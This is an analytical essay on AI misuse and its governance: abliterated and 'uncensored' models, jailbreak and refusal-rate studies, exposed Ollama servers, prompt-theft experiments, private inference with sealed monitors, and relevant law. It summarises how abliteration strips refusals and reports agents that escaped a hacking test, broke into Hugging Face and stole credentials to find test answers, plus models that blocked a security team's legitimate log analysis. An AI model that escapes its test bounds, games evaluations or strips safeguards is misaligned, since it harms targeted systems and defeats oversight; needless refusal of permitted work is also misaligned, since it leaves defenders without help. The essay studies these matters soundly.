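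The difference matters much more for some crimes than for others. A small model can write a polite notice about changed bank details or flirt with a lonely customer. LameHug got its commands from a model that would fit on one consumer graphics card, so the attackers could have run it on their own server. The infected computers would then have been somewhat easier to notice, because they would have contacted an unfamiliar address instead of a well-known AI service. Finding and exploiting flaws in a web browser takes a much stronger model. Hosts are therefore likely to lose petty fraudsters to home computers more easily than skilled hackers, although the hackers are more likely to have $240 and the knowledge to use it.

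Once a user runs the model on his own hardware, no company receives his prompts. The site he downloaded it from may have a record of the download, but it will have similar records for thousands of honest people. Police who seize his computer may find old prompts on it, like those in the logs that Cisco Talos studied. Victims still receive the emails and malware, and stolen money still has to pass through a bank or an exchange. This evidence comes later than a host's would, often after the damage is done.

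### Models that no longer refuse

Self-hosting also lets users choose a version of the model that does whatever they ask. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal activity could determine whether it refused a request. The usual way to remove this direction, called abliteration, is to record the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, find the direction in which the two differ, and alter the parameters so that the model can no longer produce that difference.

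Removing a model's safeguards once required some expertise. The law firm Akerman summarises a Financial Times investigation from May 2026 in which a free tool called Heretic removed the safeguards from open-weight models in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. The models were presumably small, since a model as large as K3 would not fit on a laptop. Heretic's developer reports that people have used the tool to make more than 3,500 modified versions of models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total.

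Most users don't need to run the tool, because others have published the modified models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) put the number at over 6,500 in July, including those labelled "uncensored" or "heretic". One "uncensored" model with 27 billion parameters had 552,026 downloads, according to Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning at 4-bit quantization*. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one person may download a model several times and an automated system may download it again whenever it restarts.

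Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model can be stripped of its refusals without being designed for either purpose. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3, which he said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Uploaders can apparently avoid removal by choosing a less explicit title, though Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

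Removing all of these models would not stop a determined criminal, who could run Heretic himself. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but argues that distributing the models to everyone is a different matter. He is probably right about people with little skill or patience. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic's developer, replies that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". Many people do want such a model for harmless work.

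Stripped models refuse far less often. In a pilot study, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against extremists' use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, while the 27 models as a whole fully refused 57%. Each request was a single attempt with no jailbreak, so the ordinary models would probably have given more help to a persistent user. The same requests succeeded 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose, but 42% when he claimed to be a researcher.

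The pilot tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed, and a model that complies may still give a bad answer. Removing a model's refusals can also damage its other abilities. But the results suggest that removing refusals makes getting an answer easier and more certain, more than it gives people information they couldn't otherwise get, because someone who lies to an ordinary model may get much of the same help.

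Users hardly need to remove the safeguards from some open-weight models, because they can easily bypass them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, and they report that the same attacks failed against Claude. In their tests, GLM-5.3 also produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability.

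The public record so far shows little damage from attackers moving to self-hosted models. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the analyst Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and investigators would have trouble identifying a model that an attacker ran privately. They could identify the model LameHug used because it was hosted and the malware contained its address.

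### Other people's servers

A criminal without a suitable graphics card can use someone else's without the owner's knowledge. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or in an office, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. The computer's owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting, and many owners who do this add no password.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for such servers over 293 days. *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, counted 175,108 of them in 130 countries. In its January coverage of the findings, The Hacker News (2026) put China's share at just over 30%. Many servers were online only briefly, and 36% appeared in the scans only once. About 23,000 were repeatedly reachable, and 5,000 of the most capable were available 87% of the time.

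These servers mostly run small, compressed models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the versions that SentinelLABS saw used four-bit compression. Even so, if each of the 5,000 best servers wrote 30 tokens a second, together they would write 13 billion a day. That is under 0.04% of the tokens that OpenRouter handles, but enough for about 65 million phishing emails of 200 tokens each.

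Nearly half of all the servers also advertised that they could use tools, such as running code or calling other software. An intruder on one of these servers might reach the owner's files as well as the model. At least 201 servers had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS could see only instructions that the servers disclosed, so the true number is probably higher. The scans counted open servers but did not measure how many of them criminals had used.

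Using an unprotected server can leave more evidence than using a private one. The server's owner could find the prompts and the sender's network address in the logs, if the software kept any and the owner checked. Researchers could also set up decoy servers and record the prompts strangers send, which would give commercial hosts the examples of real misuse that they lack. Someone who uses a stranger's server also risks sending prompts to the police.

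Shutting down the servers is harder than closing an account. Large cloud companies housed about 32% of them and could warn or disconnect their customers. Another 32% were on home and telephone-company networks, where there may be no contract that allows anyone to do this. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for 16–19% of the servers, depending on the classification method. A new version of Ollama that rejected outside requests without a password might do more good than thousands of warning letters, although it would not reach owners who never update.

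### Does monitoring only move misuse?

A host's monitoring may reduce the total amount of misuse, even though misusers have many alternatives. Criminologists have spent decades testing the claim that preventing burglary, car theft and street crime in one place only moves it elsewhere, and they have usually found it wrong or exaggerated.

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, such as better locks, lighting or cameras. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the 574 cases where evaluators had looked for it. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the place or target that the measure protected. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the size of these effects. Where crime had moved to other places, the increase there was generally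 smaller than the decrease in the protected area.

Small obstacles can have large effects. In 1980 West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Annual motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 that year to about 54,000 in 1986 (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, 1989). Few thieves who came across a tempting motorcycle had a helmet with them, and riding without one now attracted the police. Car thefts rose over the same period, but only by about 6,000.

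A refusal or a closed account may deter a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate, or an employee who wonders whether he could forge an invoice. Neither has planned much, and learning to install a model without safeguards gives them time to reconsider. Offenders who hear that one host has begun reporting people to the police may also avoid other hosts, because they cannot easily tell which ones screen prompts.

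But an AI user can change hosts far more easily than a burglar can change towns. He can switch by editing a line of text, keep the same program and model, and arrive unseen. The studies that Guerette and Bowers reviewed looked most often for crime that had moved to nearby streets, so their averages probably understate displacement between hosts. They may be a better guide to the move from a host to a private machine, which takes some effort.

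Well-resourced offenders are the hardest to deter. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of what happens when a developer withholds a dangerous AI model altogether. In it, the chance that a group has found an adequate substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

where λ measures how quickly the group can find one. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. For opportunists, whose λ may be close to zero, almost nobody would. The barrier would hold back the least dangerous attackers for longest, and would delay defenders more than the attackers it was meant for.

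These rates are assumptions, and a user banned by a host of open-weight models would need days, not a year, to find a substitute. The division between the groups still seems right. Commey also assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove a model's safeguards but that the safeguards may still deter opportunists. Ansari reached a similar conclusion by rating twenty ways to govern inference. None was adequate against a capable state that runs its own models, and those now in commercial use work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill.

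A host could therefore stop most of its offenders without preventing most of the harm. Suppose 100 fraudsters use a host, 60 of them casual and 40 determined. Each casual fraudster sends 10 harmful requests a month and each determined one sends 1,000, for a total of 40,600. The host starts monitoring and catches or frightens off all of them, but 10 of the casual fraudsters and 35 of the determined ones continue elsewhere. The number of fraudsters has fallen by 55%, but those who remain still send 35,100 harmful requests a month, only 14% fewer than before, and the host can no longer see any of them.

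The result would look much better if the determined fraudsters were less productive or less willing to move. Some offenders seem to stay with tools they know, like the Chinese influence operators who used ChatGPT through VPNs instead of a Chinese model. After Civitai's ban, only about one in seven of its celebrity models reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The same question about banks still has no good answer after half a century of monitoring.

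If one host of DeepSeek's models began to refuse fraudulent requests, OpenRouter could count how many of the refused customers sent the same request to another host within the hour. It could not count those who switched to running a model on their own hardware. To study that group, researchers would have to interview convicted fraudsters or compare the models found on computers that police seized before and after hosts became stricter.

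### Honest users leave too

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. It uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials from that machine and used them to reach other systems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the attackers turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had escaped the bounds of a hacking test and were looking for the test's answers.

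Hugging Face's security team wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would usually have taken.

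The team was also glad of the move because the logs referred to stolen credentials that it did not want to send to another company. A host with no safety classifier would have accepted the logs, but it would still have received the credentials. Better classifiers would therefore help hosts keep some security teams as customers, but not all of them.

Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Companies with plenty of their own processors can follow this advice more easily. In a comment on the announcement, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for smaller organisations, and another answered that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines. A host that relaxes its checks for verified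 security teams would have to verify them before an attack, because a team that discovers an intruder cannot wait days for approval.

These departures also change how well a host's monitor appears to work. In the earlier example of 76 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, ten security firms and biology laboratories caused half of the false alerts. If those ten moved to their own machines, precision would rise from 7% to 13%, even though the monitor had not improved and the host had lost ten honest customers. If half of the misuse moved instead, true alerts would fall to 38 and precision to less than 4%. A host that had scared off fraudsters would find its reviewers spending even more of their time on innocent people, and might decide that monitoring was no longer worth the money.

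## Monitoring without reading prompts: private inference

Hugging Face's security team had good reason to keep the stolen credentials in its logs off other companies' machines. If a host stores prompts to look for misuse, hackers can steal them and dishonest employees can read them. In November 2026 HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, published evidence that outsiders were already reading customers' prompts at several hosts. Some of the prompts came from requests marked for zero data retention.

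### Two million planted secrets

Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. There was no legitimate reason to use the keys. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that if someone tried one, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from and which model, router and privacy setting were involved. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because security software sometimes opens links automatically.

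Attackers had stolen data from three hosts, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained about 200 Amazon keys, and the attacker tried some of them within hours. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

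Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the host's systems, though KBY Technologies points out that nobody has confirmed the cause. If Dragos is right, a promise not to store prompts could not have protected these customers.

How much a host stores still affects how much an intruder can take. An intruder who copied an average OpenRouter host's live traffic for a day would get about 4.4 million requests. If the host also kept everything for 30 days, the intruder could take another 132 million. A host that kept only what a low-error classifier flagged would have about 142,000 requests stored, but many of those would come from security firms, and a hacker would find them unusually interesting.

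Dragos also found people reading prompts without breaking in. On one marketplace for inference, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected what customers sent. One seller, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Another company had been using its router to forward some traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers. It has since told Dragos that it stopped.

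The Hacker News reports that from July to October, a Chinese AI lab opened the links in over half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The lab opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection, so the marking gave no protection. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of these prompts, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

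The experiment probably undercounts theft, because it would not detect a thief who copied the prompts but never tried the keys or opened the links. But it tests whether a host or an intruder keeps text that the customer expects to disappear, which Skelton's comparison of hosts could not do.

### How the hosts replied

OpenRouter removed three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one host's entry point for a particular model. OpenRouter says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that some of these removals were precautionary and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It notified customers who might be affected and is adapting Dragos's method to test hosts continuously.

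Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the hosts. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), the three hosts that OpenRouter removed were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, but they may not be the three that Dragos found had been breached. OpenRouter links to security notices from Novita, Phala and Together AI. Together AI's notice concerns prompts that leaked from requests in June and July.

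MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, said its security monitoring system had extracted links from requests that other companies forwarded, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Some of those requests were marked for zero data retention. The incident should worry anyone who wants hosts to monitor more. MiniMax says it has switched the system off on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign that outsiders had obtained prompts or responses. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, still told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

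Dragos does not name the Chinese lab, so it may or may not be MiniMax. A monitor can reasonably open a link to check whether it leads to malware. But some links open a private document for anyone who has the address, and a monitor that follows one reads that document as well as the prompt.

### How private inference works

Private inference means running a model inside protected hardware so that the host's staff cannot read the prompts. Processors from Intel and AMD and graphics processors from Nvidia can seal off a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the people who administer it. Engineers call the sealed area a trusted execution environment. A request from, say, a law firm goes through it as follows:

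1. The host publishes the source code of the software that will handle prompts, along with a fingerprint of the finished program. Changing a single line of the program changes the fingerprint.
2. When the program starts, the hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, stating which code is running. The host cannot forge the signature because the signing key is inside the hardware.
3. The law firm's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint in the certificate with the published one. If they differ, it sends nothing.
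4. If they match, the firm's software encrypts the prompt so that only the program in the sealed area can decrypt it. A router or reseller can pass the prompt on but cannot read it.
5. Inside the sealed area, a small program decrypts the prompt and gives it to the model. It encrypts the answer before sending it back.

If an employee of the host secretly adds a line of code that saves every prompt, the fingerprint changes and the law firm's software refuses to connect. The firm no longer has to rely on the host's promise to store nothing. Miller adds that public logs can preserve the certificates, so an auditor can check months later which code was running on a particular day.

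The certificate identifies the code but does not show that it is safe. The fingerprints will match even if the published program saves prompts or has a flaw that lets an intruder in. Someone competent has to read the code, and most customers will rely on others to do it.

The host can still see metadata, which may be enough to spot a stolen key. The host could not have spotted LameHug's two repeated prompts, because proper encryption makes the same text look different each time.

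### Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice all sell private inference, and all three had serious problems in 2026. Phala sells only private inference, yet it was apparently among the hosts that OpenRouter removed. Miller reports that Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also needed access to a monitoring dashboard, which was outside the sealed area. Miller thinks the hardware should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Customers who came through OpenRouter probably relied on a label on its website instead of checking certificates themselves.

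NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got inside an environment protected by confidential computing. A flaw in the open-source program that runs NEAR AI's models let the intruder run code on one server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The intruder also downloaded account details of about 100 users from another system. NEAR AI writes that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

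Venice resells private inference from other companies. In November a researcher showed that Venice's server could replace the key that encrypts the model's answers, so a dishonest employee or an intruder could read them. Nobody has reported that this happened.

Volunteers do most of the checking that customers depend on. One group had warned in August about part of the weakness at NEAR AI, but missed two steps that the attacker used. Volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the relevant Venice code four times since March without noticing its flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services share, from 2025. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers have also attacked the hardware itself, by a method that requires controlling the server and attaching a device to its memory. A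 host has physical access to its machines or can get it from whoever owns them, so customers still have to trust the host to some extent.

Private inference is still useful despite these failures. An ordinary host's employee may need only a password to read prompts, whereas Phala's attacker needed a server with its protection bypassed and a way in through another system. But customers who choose private inference because they have something valuable to hide should expect attackers to try harder.

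### Putting the monitor inside

Private inference can prevent a host from monitoring at all. In October 2026 NEAR AI launched models for cybersecurity work that had been stripped of their tendency to refuse, and it has opened them to every account. The company says it enforces limits elsewhere. A penetration tester can use such a service to look for flaws in a client's network without showing the client's secrets to anyone. A criminal hacker gets the same confidentiality, and much of the privacy of self-hosting without having to assemble 20 data-centre processors for a model as large as Kimi K3.

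A host could instead put a safety classifier inside the sealed area, between the model and the program that decrypts prompts. The classifier would read each prompt and response, and could block a request for ransomware without any person seeing it. If the host needed to know about the request, the classifier could send it a short alert.

The certificate would cover the classifier too, so customers could check how much it reveals. If an alert can name one of ten categories and one of four levels of severity, there are only 40 possible alerts, and each carries about 5.3 bits of information. By comparison, the average agent request on OpenRouter contains about 345 kilobytes of text. An alert could still do a lot of damage if it leaked, for example if it attached "Illegal drugs, severe" to a doctor's name.

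If the host publishes the whole classifier, a fraudster can run a copy at home and reword his prompts until they pass. If the host keeps the classifier secret and publishes only its fingerprint, customers can tell when it changes but not what it flags. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the code that controls what leaves the sealed area and let independent auditors inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Customers would then have to trust the auditors, though this seems easier than trusting every employee of the host.

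### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, is meant to catch misuse that becomes apparent only across several conversations, even when a business customer has zero data retention. The customer keeps the prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

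Software examines related interactions together and produces an alert if they suggest misuse. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and may choose to share the text. If one customer's conversations together form a plan for a computer break-in, OpenAI might learn only that this customer triggered a severe cyberattack alert.

OpenAI keeps its exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, and people review those images. Private Safety Processing does not apply to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

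"Zero data retention" is a slightly odd name for this arrangement, because software can compare prompts from different days only if someone retains the text. OpenAI has changed who holds it. A hacker who wants the text must now break into a customer's systems or obtain its keys, instead of finding thousands of customers' prompts in one place. That is an improvement for a bank with a good security team, but perhaps not for a dental practice.

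The software must also be able to read the text while it works, even when the customer controls the keys. With protected hardware, the customer could release a key to a program only after checking the program's fingerprint. OpenAI's August announcement did not mention such a check. According to Miller, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published white papers on the subject, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

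Anthropic has researched confidential inference but still requires Fable traffic to be stored. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme will let eligible business customers hold the data themselves. Both companies therefore want the text stored, but they are becoming more willing to let large customers hold it.

### Who checks an alert?

Under OpenAI's system, the customer reads the conversations that trigger an alert. This works well if the customer is honest and someone else is misusing the account. If a thief uses a bank's API key to plan attacks on other companies, the bank's security staff receive the alert, read the conversations, see that no employee wrote them and cancel the key. The French-speaking hacker who spent a month on stolen Claude keys would have found it harder to hide from owners who received detailed alerts about the conversations.

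Sending the full alert to the customer works badly if the customer is a fraudster working alone. He learns which conversations triggered it and words the next ones differently. Banks keep their reports of suspicious activity secret from customers to avoid this. OpenAI limits the risk by offering zero retention only to customers it approves. A host that opens accounts for anyone with an email address would send some of its alerts to the people it was trying to catch. It could withhold the details from new customers, but then honest ones would struggle to correct mistakes.

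The host in the earlier example investigated twelve accounts with ten or more alerts and found that two belonged to fraudsters and ten to honest security firms and laboratories. If its staff could read the flagged text, they would probably clear most of the ten in an afternoon. If they saw only categories and severities, they would have to ask all twelve customers to share their conversations. Suppose seven of the honest customers agree, three refuse because they owe confidentiality to their own clients, and both fraudsters refuse. The host could then suspend all five that refused, including the three honest customers, or suspend none of them, which would make the monitor pointless because fraudsters could keep their accounts by refusing.

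A fraudster could also agree and hand over invented conversations. To prevent this, the software in the sealed area could number each exchange and sign a fingerprint of it. The host would keep the fingerprints and the customer would keep the text. If alerts concerned exchanges 212 to 230, the customer would have to produce text that matched those fingerprints. An honest customer that had deleted the text could not prove its innocence, so the host would need to tell customers in advance how long to keep their records.

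OpenAI lets customers use material from their own systems to appeal or to explain legitimate work. This is fairer than how bank customers are treated, since they never see the reports about them. But a wrongly flagged customer may still have to give up some of the confidentiality it was promised. An independent reviewer, bound by professional secrecy and paid by the host, could read the disputed passage and report only a verdict. At $150 an hour, a half-hour review would cost $75. That would be trivial for a large corporate account but more than the monthly bill of a consultancy that spends $40 a month on tokens.

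A second, larger model inside the sealed area could do some of the reviewing, rereading flagged requests with little extra computation and without any person seeing them. But it might repeat the first model's mistakes, and the host could not read the disputed requests to check. The host would learn about false alarms mainly from customers willing to share their text, who may not be typical. It could still use test accounts to estimate recall.

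### Would a host of open-weight models install one?

OpenAI can use Private Safety Processing to attract business customers who dislike Anthropic's 30-day rule. But a specialist host such as Fireworks already stores no prompts for open models by default, and no developer can make it monitor them. If it built a system like OpenAI's, it would have to pay for it and persuade customers to keep text that they don't have to keep now.

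The host might do better to sell the monitor as protection for the customer. A company whose API key leaks would want to know within hours that somebody is using it to write malware, because the company may be billed for the use and police may trace the malware to its account. Employers may also want to know if an employee is misusing the company's account, though employees may not welcome the monitoring. This would help against stolen keys, which are among the most useful tools of serious attackers. It would do little about fraudsters who open their own accounts, since they would not buy it.

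OpenRouter has more power than any single host. Miller found that it sent Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month to 11 November, which was most of Phala's traffic, and none after that. OpenRouter could likewise refuse to send requests to hosts that do not run a monitor inside protected hardware. A host without a monitor would then lose a great deal of business, and hosts that complied would not lose their OpenRouter customers to a laxer rival. So far OpenRouter has used this power mainly to protect privacy, which its customers ask for. It might lose some business if it required monitors, because customers could buy directly from a host without one.

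### The case against any scanning

Some people object to a monitor even if no human ever reads what it scans, because they think the harm begins when software judges a private conversation. People may decide not to ask a model about an illness, a divorce or an employer's crime if they know that the wrong words could trigger an alert. Scanning also searches everyone without prior suspicion, and the Cato Institute makes a similar complaint about searches of bank reports. Lawyers and doctors further object that the secrets in their prompts belong to clients and patients who never agreed to a scan.

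Opponents also fear that a scanner may later be used for other purposes. A host that can detect requests for ransomware can also detect requests for help organising a strike, and a government could order it to do so. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs on iPhones against known images of child abuse before they were uploaded to its cloud service. It dropped the plan after security researchers and privacy groups objected, partly for this reason. Supporters of private inference want a guarantee that does not depend on anyone's good intentions, so that, in Miller's words, "the provider doesn't have to be trusted".

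Businesses usually make the narrower argument that they want to control where the text of their prompts is kept. They do not necessarily mind software that checks it. According to CDO Magazine, OpenAI said that storing data for safety monitoring can conflict with companies' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve. OpenAI's system addresses most of this objection, but it does not help anyone who objects to the scan itself.

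Advocates of safety monitoring reply that misuse can violate victims' privacy. Users of the Chinese studio's dating apps confided in fake members, and the data thieves who used Claude gained access to an airline's passenger records. A classifier that reads an innocent prompt inside a sealed machine and keeps no copy reveals nothing to anyone. A host that refuses to check prompts, however, may help expose the private information of people who have never used its service.

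Protected hardware also partly addresses the fear that scanning will be extended to new targets. If a government ordered a host to add a category, the fingerprint would change, and customers could stop sending prompts before the new scanner read any. But the fingerprint would not show what had been added, and the government could give every host the same order. People who reject scanning altogether can run a model themselves if they can afford the hardware.

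Scanning is easiest to justify when the harm is severe and the classifier rarely flags legitimate users. Anthropic's two-stage system for requests about weapons of mass destruction flags very few exchanges, and running a version of it inside protected hardware would reduce most customers' privacy very little. Scanning polite business letters for invoice fraud is much harder to justify, because the scanner would have to classify an enormous number of private messages and still could not tell most of the fraudulent ones from the rest.

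## What the law requires of hosts

Hosts of open-weight models can mostly decide for themselves whether to scan customers' prompts. A government that wanted hosts to police misuse could require them to identify customers, search for misuse, report it, and stop serving offenders. American banks have all four duties in some form. Hosts in the United States and the European Union must report a few kinds of crime and refuse a few kinds of customer, but neither jurisdiction requires them to identify customers in general or search prompts.

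| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | None for hosts; a rule proposed in 2024 would cover cloud companies' foreign customers | None for hosts in general |
| Search for misuse | None | None; the Digital Services Act forbids general monitoring duties for the services it covers |
| Report misuse | Known CSAM and some other sexual crimes against children | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, if the company counts as a hosting service |
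| Stop serving offenders | Sanctioned people and organisations | Sanctioned people and organisations; hosting services must also remove illegal content they know about or risk liability for it |

### The American plan to identify cloud customers

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. An October 2023 order from President Biden would also require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

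Under the proposed rule, an American cloud company renting a server to a Brazilian firm would have to collect the firm's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses. It would also have to identify anyone who controlled the firm or owned at least 25% of it. The company would have to verify all this from documents or other records before opening the account, and keep the file for at least two years after the account closed. The same requirements would apply to free trials. An American firm would only have to satisfy the company that it and its owners were American. The agency decided against requiring national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

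A cloud company could win an exemption by running an approved programme against abuse. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the company would look for "red flags" in customers' documents, account activity and complaints from outsiders, then question the customer or suspend the account. Companies would have a better chance of exemption if they joined a consortium that shared detection methods and gave tools to smaller firms. This arrangement is sensible because it would give companies a commercial reason to monitor. Those that did it well could spare their honest customers the paperwork.

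### Would the rule cover a seller of tokens?

The proposed rule applies to services that provide computing resources on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A host that sells tokens probably falls outside this definition, because its customers pick a model from its list and send it text, whereas someone who rents a bare server can install anything on it.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the wording in much the same way for cloud business software, such as spreadsheets. But it points out that the agency also meant to include proxy services and services that translate web names into network addresses. Customers of those services don't install software either, and a router looks like a proxy.

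Hosts that run customers' own models, as Fireworks mostly does, are closer to meeting the definition. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, found that the definition could cover platforms where customers run their own software. The agency would have to decide whether a customer's altered parameters count as software under the definition.

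If sellers of tokens are exempt, the rule would do little about misuse of hosts, but it would make one of the main ways of switching from a host to private computing less anonymous. A fraudster in Spain could buy DeepSeek tokens from an American host with an email address and a payment card, but he would have to prove his identity to rent an American graphics processor and run the same model privately. He could avoid this requirement by renting from a foreign company, or from an American company's foreign subsidiary, which the agency chose to exclude.

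Commerce appears never to have finished the identification rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed in March 2025, under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order is still in effect, and a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the steps taken against foreign hacking. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not mention the rule in its 2026 summary of Commerce's plans for trade-related rules, which suggests that the department is not in a hurry to finish it. But Commerce could probably revive it without a new law from Congress.

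### When Anthropic had to know its users' nationality

A company can struggle to comply with a new legal duty that depends on a fact it has never recorded. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

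Network addresses and billing details would not have been enough for Anthropic to identify foreign persons. Under the export rules, a French engineer on a temporary visa in Ohio is a foreign person, although he may have an American address, bank card and employer, while an American on holiday in Paris is not. Anthropic would have needed to see passports or residence papers, including those of each employee who used the model through a business account. Fable 5 later went back on sale.

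The directive concerned who may use a model, not misuse, but a sudden duty to identify customers would cause hosts of open-weight models the same difficulty. A host that receives requests through a router may know a customer only as a string of letters and numbers. It would need time to collect names, and the router's operator would have to agree to pass them on.

A similar order would also achieve less against an open-weight model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable everywhere because it controls every copy. If Commerce gave one American host the same order about a DeepSeek model, the host's foreign customers could buy access to the same model from a host in Singapore the same day. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

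Computing hardware is one such chokepoint, and in November the Commerce Department tightened its control over it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using over the internet the chips they are not allowed to buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, or in other places under similar restrictions. Data centres that already provide that much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

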